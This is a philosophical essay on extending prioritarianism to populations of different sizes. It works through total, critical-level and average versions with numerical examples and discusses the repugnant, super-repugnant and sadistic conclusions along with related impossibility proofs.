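# Prioritarianism for variable populations and its repugnant and sadistic implications

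## How priority for the worse off is extended to populations of different sizes

Prioritarianism is a view in moral philosophy and welfare economics about what makes one outcome better than another. It holds that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarianism gives a benefit of a given size the same weight whoever receives it. Egalitarians also favour the worse off, but because they think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians need not think this, because they are concerned with how badly off a person is in absolute terms, which would matter just as much if nobody else existed.

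The philosopher Derek Parfit brought prioritarianism to prominence in a 1991 lecture, and most of the debate since has concerned outcomes in which the same people exist. But climate policy, public health programmes and decisions about having children all change how many people will live, and which people. Philosophers call a ranking of populations that may differ in size and membership a population axiology. To turn prioritarianism into one, we must decide what an extra person's existence contributes to the value of an outcome, because the original view does not settle this.

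### The view for a fixed population

Parfit's opening example, which he took from Thomas Nagel, involves a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) assigns each child a well-being level, which measures how good the child's whole life is for that child, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. If the family moves to the city, where the second child can get treatment, the healthy child is at level 20 and the other at 10. If they move to the suburb, the levels are 25 and 9. A utilitarian prefers the suburb because its total is larger, 34 against 30. A prioritarian may prefer the city, because gains lower on the scale count for more, and the one unit the second child gains there is lower on the scale than the five the healthy child loses.

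The formal version replaces each well-being level w with a transformed value g(w) and adds up the results:

value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

The transformation function g must be strictly increasing and strictly concave in well-being w, so each further unit of well-being adds value, but less than the unit before it.

Any g of this shape yields a prioritarian ranking, so prioritarianism is a family of views that differ in how much priority they give the worse off, and they can rank the city and the suburb in Parfit's case differently. The city ranks higher only if g(10) − g(9) exceeds g(25) − g(20). With g(w) = √w, the suburb ranks higher, with a sum of 8 against about 7.63 for the city. With g(w) = −1/w, which is also increasing and strictly concave above zero but more sharply curved, the city ranks higher, at −0.150 against −0.151.

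What the members of the family share comes out in three axioms.

- **Pigou-Dalton.** Moving well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person, without loss and without reversing their positions, is an improvement. Going from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5) is such a transfer.
- **Separability.** People unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking of its outcomes. Suppose that (6, 6, 2, 2) beats (9, 4, 2, 2). Then (6, 6, 70, 40) must also beat (9, 4, 70, 40), since the last two people fare the same within each pair.
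- **Continuity.** If one outcome is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change in everyone's well-being.

Each axiom excludes a rival to prioritarianism. Utilitarianism violates Pigou-Dalton because it ranks outcomes by total well-being, which a transfer without loss does not change. Rankings that weight people by their position from worst off to best off violate separability because an unaffected person's level can change someone else's position, and so their weight. Leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and considers others only to break ties, violates continuity because it lets a minute loss to the worst off outweigh any gain to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that only prioritarian rankings satisfy all the axioms together with the background conditions that only well-being matters, that it does not matter who has which level, and that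 a gain for some with no loss for others is an improvement.

Economists reached the same structure in a different way. In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) call any ranking by a sum of transformed well-being "generalized utilitarian". Prioritarian rankings are those in which the transformation g is strictly concave. They stress that separability is attractive in practice because each generation can have its own ranking of the changes that affect only that generation, consistent with the ranking for everyone.

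### Why the zero point starts to matter

When two outcomes contain the same number of people, as in the parent's choice between city and suburb, we can rank them without deciding which lives are worth living. If we add a constant k to g, each person contributes g(w) + k. With N people in each outcome, both sums change by Nk and the ranking stays the same. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the value of g(0) or on the neutral level, which is the level of a life neither worth living nor worth not living.

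Suppose one outcome contains N people and another contains N + 1. The constant adds Nk to one sum and (N + 1)k to the other, and the extra k can determine which outcome is better. Take the function √(w + 100), where w is a person's wellbeing and 0 is neutral. With no constant, a person at −36 contributes 8, so creating a life well below neutral improves the outcome. If we subtract 10 from the function, the same life contributes −2 and a life at 0 contributes nothing. If we subtract 12 instead, even a life at 21, which is worth living, contributes −1. These three versions disagree about creating people, but we cannot use evidence from fixed-population cases to choose between them because they rank all outcomes containing the same people in the same way.

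In 2004 Parfit suggested "quarantining" comparisons between populations of different sizes. In 2012 he went further and held that prioritarianism does not apply where different people would exist in the different outcomes, so that "we need other principles" there. Matthew Adler, in *Future Generations: A Prioritarian View* (2009), likewise separates a core case from departures that include varying population size, and finds some plausibility in ignoring the interests of a person who does not exist in one of the outcomes. Such restrictions leave prioritarianism with little to cover, because most large policies alter who meets whom and when children are conceived, so within a few generations hardly anyone exists in both outcomes. If Parfit's later restriction holds, nearly all long-run policy will have to be assessed by other principles, and it would be odd if those gave no priority to the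 worse off.

### Three formulas

The extensions that philosophers discuss most keep the transformation function and differ in what they do with the number of people.

*Total prioritarianism* ranks populations by the plain sum, with the constant chosen so that a neutral life adds nothing:

g(w₁) + … + g(w_n), where g(0) = 0

In *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (2024), Tomi Francis includes the same requirement in the definition, so the function must equal zero at the neutral level.

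*Critical-level prioritarianism* subtracts a fixed amount for each person:

[g(w₁) − g(c)] + … + [g(w_n) − g(c)], where c is above 0

A life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds the critical level c, because subtracting the constant g(c) from every term raises the point at which an extra life makes no difference from 0 to c.

*Average prioritarianism* divides by the number of people:

[g(w₁) + … + g(w_n)] / n

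With n the same on both sides, all three reduce to the ranking of the previous section. A single function will serve to compare them here and throughout:

g(w) = √(w + 100) − 10, for w of at least −100

One example of a function that gives priority to the worse off is g(w) = √(w + 100) − 10, where w is a person's wellbeing. Its values include g(300) = 10, g(44) = 2, g(21) = 1, g(0) = 0, g(−19) = −1, g(−36) = −2, g(−75) = −5 and g(−100) = −10. The slope of g is 0.1 at −75 and 0.025 at 300, so a small benefit counts four times as much for someone at −75 as for someone at 300. Transferring 40 units from a person at 44 to a person at −36 leaves both at 4 and raises the sum of their g values from 0 to about 0.4, as the Pigou-Dalton principle requires.

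Start with two people at 300 and 44, set the critical level at 44, and add a third person without affecting the first two.

| Population | Total | Critical-level (c = 44) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 44 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 300, 44 and a new life at 69 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| 300, 44 and a new life at 21 | 13 | 7 | 4.33 |
| 300, 44 and a new life at −19 | 11 | 5 | 3.67 |

Adding the life at 69 makes the population better according to the total and critical-level views, but worse according to the average view. Adding the life at 21 makes it better according to the total view only. The average view's verdicts also depend on how well off the existing people are. If the first two people had both been at −36, adding the life at 21 would have raised the average from −2 to −1. Average prioritarianism is therefore not separable when population size varies, although it is when population size is fixed.

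In *Utils and Shmutils*, a review essay on Adler's later work, Nebel (2021) calls the total view, which takes the plain sum, the most natural extension and notes that Adler endorsed it in 2009 before moving to a critical level above zero. The reason for moving is that the total view implies the repugnant conclusion, that any population of excellent lives is worse than some larger population of lives barely worth living. But the critical-level and average views are open to the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with negative well-being can be better than adding people with positive well-being. A more basic objection to the total view concerns whether the function g can exist at all.

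### Brown's objection and the unit of well-being

Economists addressed the extension before the philosopher Campbell Brown did. Blackorby and colleagues had added a critical level to sums of transformed well-being for populations that vary. Philosophers had discussed prioritarianism almost entirely for fixed populations, and Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, set out to extend that discussion to variable ones. Brown argues that the simplest formulation of prioritarianism is untenable for variable populations, and proposes several revised formulations as more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the paper as a challenge to applying prioritarianism to both positive and negative well-being levels when populations vary. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, credits Brown with showing more exactly that if well-being has a ratio scale and levels can fall on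 either side of zero, a standard requirement on rankings rules out priority weighting.

On a ratio scale, zero is fixed and it makes sense to call one life twice as good as another, but the unit is arbitrary, as it is with mass or length. Halving the unit doubles every number without changing anyone's life, so it seems that doubling every number should never change a ranking. Nebel calls this requirement multiplicative invariance: one list of well-being levels is at least as good as another if and only if the same holds after multiplying every level in both lists by the same positive number k.

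The clash with priority weighting then takes four steps.

1. Ranking by the sum of g(kw) must agree with ranking by the sum of g(w). Two continuous sums of this kind agree on every comparison only if one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Since g(0) = 0, the constant is zero, so g(kw) = a(k) × g(w) for every w, positive or negative.
2. Rescaling by j and then by k is the same as rescaling by jk, so a(jk) = a(j) × a(k). For a continuous increasing g, this forces a(k) = kʳ for some positive exponent r.
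3. Setting w at 1 and then at −1 gives the whole function. Above zero it is A × wʳ and below zero it is −B × |w|ʳ, with A and B positive. The exponent is the same on both sides because the same a(k) governs both.
4. Above zero, the curve is strictly concave only if r is below 1. Below zero, it is strictly concave only if r is above 1. No exponent does both.

If r = ½, equalising between two people with bad lives makes things worse. Two people at −100 and −36 contribute −10 and −6, for a sum of −16. Moving both to −68, their average, lowers the sum to about −16.5. The option that comes closest to working is r = 1 with B larger than A, which gives a line with a kink at zero. It favours people with bad lives over people with good ones, but gives no priority to the worse off within either group, which is far less than prioritarians want.

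Nebel has another proof that works directly from the axioms, and it also works with the numbers of the running example. Lives at 44 and −36 cancel out, so for four people (44, −36, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). By multiplicative invariance, the comparison still holds when every number is doubled, so (88, −72, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Transferring 44 units from the first person to the third, and then 36 from the fourth to the second, gives (44, −36, 44, −36). Both transfers are Pigou-Dalton improvements, so this distribution is better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But by separability and anonymity it is also exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), since it only adds one cancelling pair to another. The contradiction does not need populations of different sizes, since four people exist throughout. Allowing population size to vary adds a reason why zero must be the neutral level, and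 with it a reason to expect negative numbers.

Under total prioritarianism, the unit used to measure well-being can affect whether adding the same lives is an improvement or a worsening. In the running example, adding one life at 44 and one at −36 is exactly neutral, because their contributions are 2 and −2. Doubling the unit halves the numbers to 22 and −18, and the same formula then gives an improvement of about 0.1. Halving the original unit doubles the numbers to 88 and −72, which gives a worsening of about 1.0.

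One response is to keep the requirement and exclude negative levels of well-being. This leaves the Atkinson family of functions, which consists of power functions and the logarithm, and Adler favours it for this reason. *Adler's Defence of Prioritarianism* (Brown, 2017) lists the restriction to non-negative well-being among its main criticisms. The restriction is hard to accept because some lives do seem worth not living, and a method for ranking uncertain policies has to cover such lives if there is any chance that they will occur.

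Moving zero down to the lowest level in any available option does not help either. Nebel imagines that Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and that we can benefit each by 1 or Bob alone by 3. With zero at their present level and g(w) = √w, the sums are 2 and about 1.73, so benefiting both is better. Now add a third option that would make each of them worse off by 100. Zero drops by 100 and the sums become about 20.10 and 20.15, so adding an option that nobody would choose makes benefiting Bob alone better than benefiting both. Placing zero at the worst possible life avoids this, if there is a worst possible life, but then the total view with a square root ranks any number of excellent lives below a large enough number of lives just above that level.

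### Tying the function to well-being itself

The better reply accepts that the unit of well-being is arbitrary but rejects multiplicative invariance. Nebel argues that inferring the invariance from the arbitrariness of the unit confuses two operations. Changing the unit from "utils" to "shmutils" relabels the same lives, whereas doubling everyone's well-being changes the lives themselves. If g takes bare numbers as inputs, the two operations look identical, since both turn 44 into 88. If g takes amounts of well-being, as a law of physics takes 5 kilograms rather than the number 5, the operations are different, and only the change of unit has to preserve the ranking.

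To repair the running example, we must treat the 100 inside the square root as an amount of well-being, 100 of the original units, and convert it along with everything else when the units change. In units twice as large, a well-being level of v equals 2v in the original units, so the function becomes √(2v + 100) − 10. The two lives at 22 and −18 now give √144 − 10 = 2 and √64 − 10 = −2, so adding them is neutral again.

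Other functions need the same treatment. The Kolm-Pollak function, −e^(−λw), is increasing and strictly concave at every level of well-being, positive or negative, so it avoids the problem with negative well-being. The total view needs 1 − e^(−λw), so that a neutral life counts for zero. Here λ must be a quantity "per unit of well-being", which changes with the unit so that λw stays the same. Nebel compares this to exponential decay, where a substance can have a half-life of one year even though the year is not the uniquely correct unit of time.

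Such a function does respond to real changes of scale. Nebel's later paper, which replaces numerical well-being levels with the values they stand for, compares two populations. In one, everyone is at a certain level, the inverse of λ in the formula above. In the other, half the people are at half that level and half are at twice that level. The function ranks the equal population as better, but if everyone's well-being in both populations is halved, it ranks the unequal one as better. Multiplicative invariance forbids this reversal, but it is not obvious that anything else should. A gap between two wonderful lives differs from a proportionally equal gap between two lives barely worth living, and a view may weigh them differently.

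This approach requires a constant, either the amount of well-being that the running example calls 100 or the size of λ, and the facts about how well off people are do not determine its value. Nebel concedes that an extra constant may count against a theory if we have no independent reason to believe in it, but replies that physicists accept the gravitational constant because their best law requires it. The comparison is limited, as Nebel partly allows, because physicists can measure the gravitational constant, while a prioritarian can only adjust λ until the verdicts about particular cases look right, and people disagree about those cases.

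Still, I do not think the need for a special amount of well-being is a decisive objection, and critical-level prioritarians already accept one, their critical level c. Multiplicative invariance rules out c too, because if adding a life at 44 is neutral, then after rescaling, adding a life at 22 or 440 must also be neutral. The total view needs a second special level besides zero once its function has to cover both good and bad lives, although it had seemed simpler than the critical-level view because it appeared to need only zero.

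## Total prioritarianism and the repugnant conclusion

Under total prioritarianism, adding any life worth living improves an outcome, and can improve it more than giving the same well-being to someone who already exists. On the running function, g(w) = √(w + 100) − 10, creating a person at 21 adds 1 to the sum, while giving 21 units to someone already at 300 adds only about 0.52. The new person's units count for more because the first units of well-being in any life carry the most weight. As Holtug (2007) points out in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, this is not a preference for possible people as such.

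### From the repugnant to the super-repugnant conclusion

To derive the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit named, suppose N people live at a high level h, and let ℓ be a level just above zero. Since g is increasing and g(0) = 0, g(ℓ) is positive. By the total view, M people at ℓ are then better than the N people at h whenever

M > N × g(h) / g(ℓ)

For any N, h and ℓ, some number M satisfies this, which proves the conclusion. Ten people at level 300 have a total value of 100. A life at level 21 contributes 1, so 101 people at that level have a total value of 101 and are the better population. If level 21 seems too high for a life barely worth living, 2,005 people at level 1 are also better than the ten at level 300.

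Total utilitarians face the same conclusion, but only with a larger population. Ten people at 300 have a total well-being of 3,000, so it takes 143 people at 21 to exceed it. For a total prioritarian, 101 people at 21 are enough, although their total is only 2,121. Total prioritarianism therefore implies the super-repugnant conclusion that a larger population of barely good lives can be better even when its total well-being is smaller.

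The result holds for any strictly concave g with g(0) = 0. Such a function gives less value per unit of well-being as lives get better, so g(h)/g(ℓ) is smaller than h/ℓ. If N is large enough, some whole number M lies between N · g(h)/g(ℓ) and N · h/ℓ. M people at ℓ then have less total well-being than N people at h, but more total value. In the example, M can be any whole number from 101 to 142.

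How much well-being can be lost in this way depends on how steep g is just above zero. On the running function, each unit above the neutral level counts for at most 0.05, so a population needs more than 2,000 units to beat a value of 100, and less than a third of the original 3,000 can be lost. With g(w) = √w there is no such minimum, because the slope grows without limit as w approaches zero. On that function, 17,321 people at level 0.0001, with less than 2 units in total, are better than ten people at 300.

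### Welfare diffusion

Persson (2010), in *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare*, traces the problem to what he calls the desirability of welfare diffusion. Prioritarians must hold that it is better to spread a quantity of well-being over as many recipients as possible, so that each gets a minimal benefit, and that the result would still be better in one respect even if the quantity shrank. On the running function, 3,000 units of well-being have a value of 100 if ten people share them equally, about 124 if thirty do, and about 150 if three thousand do.

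In *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, Tomi Francis uses two cases to show what is odd about this. It is plausible that ten people at 49 are better than five at 100 and five at 0. It is much less plausible that they are better than five at 100 and nobody else. But a total prioritarian cannot treat the cases differently, since neither a person at the neutral level of 0 nor a person who never exists adds anything to the total. In both cases, the running function gives the ten people about 22.1 and the five at 100 about 20.7.

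One might doubt that we have an intuitive grasp of total well-being, especially if the numbers come from the theory of rational choice under risk. Francis answers that this doubt would also undermine prioritarianism, because without a sense of how large benefits are, we have no reason to think that equal benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. In any case, we can choose a scale we do understand, such as one on which a unit is worth a year of life at some fixed good quality.

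### Parfit's restriction and Francis's first proof

A prioritarian could reply that all this comes from adding up g(w) across populations of different sizes, which the original view doesn't require. Parfit restricted the view to outcomes containing the same people. He did so when discussing the suggestion that we have prioritarian reasons to have children because possible people would be badly off if they never existed. He answered that people who never exist are not among the badly off.

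Michael Otsuka considers this restriction unstable because he finds no plausible rationale for it that fits the rest of Parfit's defence of priority. The principles that might justify it, which focus on how much particular people stand to gain or lose, lead instead to a view about people's competing claims. According to *Equality or priority about competing claims?* (2022), the egalitarian version of that view breaks down when applied to the claims of people who may never exist, and the prioritarian version gives an implausible, anti-prioritarian verdict in certain cases involving one person.

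Francis grants the restriction and argues that it doesn't help. The argument uses three principles, and only the first is prioritarian.

- **Strong Pigou-Dalton.** A transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is still an improvement if a small enough amount of well-being leaks away. For any two starting levels and any amount a, there is a small ε such that giving a − ε to the lower person is better than giving a to the higher person and ε to the lower.
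- **Mere Addition.** Adding lives worth living, with no effect on anyone else, does not make an outcome worse.
- **Different-Number Egalitarian Dominance.** Suppose everyone in one population has an equally good life, worth living, and all of them also exist in a second population. If the first has the greater total, and each of its members is better off than anyone in the second, then the first is at least as good.

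The last principle amounts to denying that welfare diffusion is desirable. Francis proves (Proposition 1) that no transitive ranking satisfies all three principles, and the proof needs only two people.

1. Start with one person at 50 and another at 0, and 50 units to give. By Strong Pigou-Dalton, (50, 50 − ε) is better than (100, ε) for some small ε.
2. By Different-Number Egalitarian Dominance, the first person alone at 100 is at least as good as (50, 50 − ε), since the total is larger by ε and 100 is above both levels.
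3. By transitivity, the first person alone at 100 is better than (100, ε).
4. But (100, ε) only adds a life worth living to that person's, so by Mere Addition it cannot be worse.

With the running function, ε can be 3. The value of the pair (50, 47) is then about 4.37, that of the pair (100, 3) about 4.29, and that of the single person at 100 about 4.14, so total prioritarians escape the contradiction by rejecting dominance. One reason to reject it is that it looks doubtful when one of the populations is a single person. Many of us would prefer ten billion people at 100 to one person at a hundred billion. But limiting dominance to large populations does not help prioritarians, because the proof also works with n people in place of each person.

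Someone could instead keep Mere Addition and dominance but give up priority among people with good lives. Francis proves that we must rank populations without bad lives by total well-being if we accept slightly stronger versions of both principles and the weak assumption that a benefit to the worse off matters at least as much as an equal benefit to the better off. This ranking avoids the super-repugnant conclusion but implies the ordinary one.

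### Separability and the critical-level views

Egalitarians have a natural reason to reject Mere Addition, because the new person at ε makes the population unequal. Prioritarians cannot give this reason, because they care only about absolute levels. Francis takes separability to express that concern and extends the principle to populations of any size: X is at least as good as Y if and only if X with further people Z added is at least as good as Y with Z added. If a ranking violates the extended principle, how X compares with Y depends on people whose lives are the same either way, which prioritarians object to when the population is fixed.

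Suppose, then, that adding someone at 21 makes some outcome worse. By separability, it makes every outcome worse, so one person at −1 is better than that person together with another at 21. It seems undeniable that two people at 1, whose lives are worth living, are better than one person at −1, whose life is not. By transitivity, (1, 1) is better than (−1, 21). The same reasoning applies to levels as close to zero as we like, so sparing one person a pinprick that would take them just below neutral would matter more than a gain of nearly 21 units for someone else. Only those who give absolute priority to people below neutral could accept this.

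Critical-level prioritarians reject the second step. With the critical level at 44, two lives at 1 contribute about −3.9, which is worse than the contribution of about −2.1 from one life at −1. Francis's Proposition 2 is meant to apply to them as well, by replacing Mere Addition with the weaker claim that there is some level, perhaps a very high one, at which extra lives never make things worse. Critical-level prioritarians accept this claim for any level above the critical one.

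The proof then requires a stronger principle about fixed populations, Priority-Utility Trade-off. It says that, however good the worst-off person's life is, there are cases in which bringing everyone to the same intermediate level is better even though it reduces total well-being by more than that person originally had. In Francis's example, one person is at 100 and another at 1,001, and it seems better for both to be at 500. But by dominance, the second person alone at 1,001 is at least as good as two people at 500, who have 1,000 between them. This person alone is therefore better than (1,001, 100), so adding a life at 100 makes things worse. If the critical level is above 100, the same argument works with higher numbers. On the running function with a critical level of 44, the pair at 500 scores about 25.0 and the single person at 1,001 about 21.2, so this critical-level view also favours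 diffusion.

Francis sees no way for prioritarians to reject the trade-off principle, and concludes that no plausible version of their view avoids welfare diffusion. This conclusion is too strong. The function g(w) = w + 50(1 − e^(−w/50)) is strictly concave everywhere and gives a small benefit at the neutral level twice the weight of one far above it. With a critical level of 30, each life contributes its well-being minus a penalty of about 2.56 + 50e^(−w/50), which is larger for worse lives. Whenever dominance applies, the smaller population has more well-being, no more people and a lower penalty for each of them, so it is better. This version of prioritarianism therefore avoids welfare diffusion completely. However, it gives almost no priority to the worse off among people who are all well off, so (1,001, 100) is better than (500, 500), and it implies that adding some lives worth living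 makes an outcome worse.

### Treating possible people differently

Francis also considers Parfit's earlier idea of quarantine, that if every theory had difficulties when population size varies, those difficulties would be no reason to doubt prioritarianism in particular. But total utilitarians avoid welfare diffusion, so welfare diffusion does count against prioritarianism, as one of the many objections that all theories of population face.

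Another approach is to give priority to only some of the people involved. Holtug examines a view that gives priority to necessary people, who exist in both of the outcomes compared, and counts the well-being of contingent people, who exist in only one, as a utilitarian would. If the two populations in the super-repugnant conclusion have no members in common, that conclusion no longer follows. But Holtug shows that the view violates transitivity. We can see this with the running function if each unit of well-being for a contingent person counts for 0.025, the weight of a unit at 300.

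| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 156 | 0 | never exists |
| B | 75 | 75 | never exists |
| C | 75 | never exists | 76 |

B is better than A because Ann and Bob exist in both, and their transformed values add up to about 6.5 in B and 6 in A. C is better than B because Ann's level is the same and Cara has one unit more than Bob. But A is better than C, because Ann's transformed value is about 2.8 higher in A, while Cara's 76 units count for only 1.9. As Holtug observes, this cycle arises because a unit of well-being has different values in different comparisons, so replacing the utilitarian part with some other principle would not remove it.

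Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that "better than" is transitive. If they are right, Francis's proofs fail, since both rely on transitivity to combine comparisons between fixed populations with comparisons between populations of different sizes. But then we have to choose among A, B and C when each is worse than another. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, notes that if an act is right only when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, every act in such a choice is wrong. Arrhenius also argues that the impossibility theorems of population ethics, which show that attractive principles conflict, can be proved without assuming transitivity. Rejecting transitivity therefore has a serious drawback and may not resolve these conflicts.

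Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, counts gains and losses to everyone who exists in either outcome. This requires comparing a person's life with that person's non-existence, which many philosophers consider incoherent. Adler finds the comparison plausible and assigns non-existence the same level as a neutral life. The usual axioms for fixed populations then extend to variable ones and yield the repugnant conclusion without any function g.

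1. Start with ten people at 300 and add 133 people at 0. Nobody gains or loses, so the outcome is equally good.
2. Share the 3,000 units equally among the 143 people, who are then at about 20.98. By Pigou-Dalton this is an improvement.
3. Raise everyone to 21, which is better for all of them.
4. Replace these people with any other 143 people at 21. It does not matter who has which level, so the outcome is equally good.

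Adler's axioms lead only to the utilitarian figure of 143 people. To get down to 101, we must also accept transfers that lose some well-being. The proof assumes that numbers can measure well-being, and Adler describes a case where they can't. If any gain in knowledge makes a life better than any amount of pleasure could, then perhaps no number of lives that exceed neutral ones only in pleasure could outweigh lives rich in knowledge. For those who think well-being is measurable, Adler's approach gives a reason to prefer the total view to the critical-level and average views, because of the three, only total prioritarianism satisfies the extended axioms.

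### Is total prioritarianism still better than total utilitarianism?

Holtug once thought total utilitarianism was a more plausible view about population than total prioritarianism, but later came to think this was a mistake. One reason is the negative repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives just barely not worth living is worse than ten billion lives of extreme misery. Both views imply it, but a prioritarian requires more of the mildly bad lives. Ten people at −75 have a total of −750 and a transformed value of −50. Forty people at −19 are already worse for a utilitarian, with a total of −760, but it takes 51 to be worse for a prioritarian. Holtug adds that prioritarians should find this conclusion more disturbing than the positive one, because they think it is more important to raise someone from −10 to −1 than from 1 to 10.

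The other main reason is what Holtug calls the weak asymmetry, the view that a life at −w makes an outcome worse by more than a life at w makes it better. Adding one person at 75 and one at −75 changes the running sum by about 3.2 − 5, or −1.8, whereas the utilitarian total would not change. On the stronger and better-known asymmetry, bad lives make an outcome worse but good lives never make it better. Holtug notes that this implies it would be better, other things being equal, if people stopped having children, since no number of happy lives could make up for a single miserable one. The weak asymmetry gives extra weight to misery without implying this.

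Holtug's third reason is less convincing. If we raise both populations in the repugnant conclusion by the same amount, so that we compare excellent lives with ecstatic ones, the conclusion seems less repugnant. Holtug suggests that prioritarians can explain this better than utilitarians can, because the worse-off people now have better lives. But when both levels rise by 100 in the running example, the number of people required falls by about three quarters on both views, from 101 to 26 for the prioritarian and from 143 to 34 for the utilitarian.

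Total utilitarianism implies that for any population there is a better one consisting of a single, sufficiently well-off person, as Stroppa notes in *The Monstrous Conclusion*. Some prioritarians can also avoid this implication. Stroppa does so with a version of g that has an upper limit, such as 1 − e^(−λw), under which no life can contribute more than 1. But the limit makes the super-repugnant conclusion worse. If w is one hundredth of 1/λ, then 1,006 lives at that level are better than ten lives at any level, however much more total well-being the ten have.

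Holtug's two better reasons do not offset the super-repugnant conclusion, because we can have the advantages they describe without it. Those advantages depend on how g curves at welfare levels below zero, whereas the super-repugnant conclusion comes from the curve above zero. Francis mentions a view that gives priority only to people below the neutral level. On such a view it still takes more mildly bad lives to outweigh extreme misery, and a life at −w still counts for more than a life at w, but 101 people at 21 are no longer better than ten at 300. However, the view gives no priority to the worse off among people whose lives are worth living, including the two children in Parfit's example. The case for accepting the super-repugnant conclusion therefore depends on how sure we are that the child at 9 should come before the child at 20.

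## Critical levels, averages and the sadistic conclusion

Critical-level prioritarians avoid the repugnant conclusion by denying that every life worth living makes an outcome better. On the running function, g(w) = √(w + 100) − 10, a critical level of 44 means that each life contributes g(w) − 2, since g(44) = 2. Ten people at 300 then have a value of 80, while 101 people at 21 have a value of −101, and adding more people at 21 lowers the value further. So no number of lives below the critical level can be better than the ten lives at 300.

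The drawback is that creating enough people with good lives can be worse than creating one person with a bad life, even when nobody else is affected. With c at 44, a life at 21 contributes −1 and a life at −19 contributes −3. Adding four people at 21 therefore contributes −4, which is worse than adding one person at −19. Arrhenius (2000) called this the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

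Priority for the worse off softens this a little. Under prioritarianism, three people at 21 are only as bad as one at −19, since each side contributes −3 in total. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts 44 from well-being itself, so each person at 21 contributes −23 and the person at −19 contributes −63. Three people at 21 are then worse, with a total of −69. The same softening occurs with any strictly concave g, because such a function falls faster lower down the scale and so puts a bad life further below the critical level, relative to a mediocre one, than well-being itself does. It takes seven lives at 21 to be worse than one life at −100 under critical-level utilitarianism, and thirteen under prioritarianism.

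But the number is always finite. Arrhenius notes that using a strictly concave function makes no difference to the argument. He also derives a stronger version, that for any population of people with negative well-being there is a worse one in which everyone has positive well-being. For example, a thousand people at −100 have a total value of −12,000, and on this view 12,001 people at 21 are worse.

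### Why moving the critical level does not help

The problem does not depend on choosing 44. Suppose a view ranks populations by the sum of g(w) − g(c), where g is any strictly increasing function.

1. If c is at or below zero, a life at any level ℓ above zero contributes a positive amount, g(ℓ) − g(c). Enough of these lives will exceed the value of any population of excellent lives, which is the repugnant conclusion.
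2. If c is above zero, choose a level a between zero and c, and a level b below zero. Lives at a contribute a negative amount. Adding m of them is worse than adding one life at b whenever m > [g(c) − g(b)] / [g(c) − g(a)], which is the sadistic conclusion.

Neither step uses concavity, so no degree of priority avoids the dilemma. A negative critical level is worse than a critical level of zero, because it leads to both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. If c is −36, a life at −19 contributes 1 and a life at 21 contributes 3, so adding four people at −19 is better than adding one at 21.

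The second step assumes that there is a well-being level between zero and c. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, considers the case where well-being comes in discrete steps and c is the first step above neutral. Neutral lives then make things worse, so a large enough population of them is worse than any given population of awful lives. This is milder than the sadistic conclusion, but still hard to accept.

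Thornley also argues that a critical level only relocates the repugnance, including in prioritarian views. With c at 44, two thousand people at 45 are better than ten at 300, while three thousand people at 43 are worse than ten at −100. A difference of two units, which might amount to a couple of sore fingers in a long life, determines whether a large enough population is better than any amount of bliss or worse than any amount of agony.

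### Averaging

Average prioritarianism blocks the repugnant conclusion more directly. People at welfare level 21 have an average priority-weighted welfare of 1, however many there are, and ten people at 300 have an average of 10.

Adding one person at −19 to those ten people lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at 21 lowers it to 5.5, so it is better to add the person whose life is not worth living. Adding just two people at 21 would also be worse, since it lowers the average to 8.5. The added lives need not even be mediocre. Adding ten people at 125 lowers the average to 7.5, while adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 8.2.

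These cases also show why averaging violates separability. On their own, ten people at 21 are better than one person at −19, with averages of 1 and −1. Adding ten people at 300 to each outcome reverses the ranking, although those ten fare the same in both. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, regards this kind of reversal as apparently fatal to average views, because we should not have to find out how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whom to bring into existence. The reversal is especially awkward for prioritarians because they care about absolute levels.

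The average view has a further problem that a positive critical level avoids. If ten people are at −75, adding ten more at −36 raises average priority-weighted wellbeing from −5 to −3.5. On this view, creating ten lives not worth living would be an improvement.

Some economists and philosophers have tried to combine the total and average views. Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average well-being by a factor that grows with population size but levels off, so his view behaves like the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. For n people, the factor is 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, with k between 0 and 1. If we replace well-being with g, the view still implies the sadistic conclusion. With k at 0.9, adding the person at −19 to ten people at 300 gives a value of about 61.8, while adding ten people at 21 instead gives about 48.3.

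Thomas observes that a separable view, prioritarian or not, can avoid the repugnant conclusion only if it has a critical level or treats some goods as lexically superior, so that no quantity of a lesser good can outweigh them. A view that adds up real numbers cannot rank goods this way, because enough copies of any positive number will add up to more than any other number.

### Ng's argument and a theorem for a wider class

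A 1989 argument by Ng shows that the conflict does not depend on adding up g. The argument combines mere addition with a principle Ng calls non-anti-egalitarianism, which Arrhenius formulates as the claim that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

1. Start with ten people at 300 and add a thousand people at 1. By mere addition, this is not worse.
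2. The 1,010 people have 4,000 units between them. Put everyone at 4 instead, for a total of 4,040. By non-anti-egalitarianism, this is better.
3. By transitivity, 1,010 people at 4 are not worse than ten people at 300.

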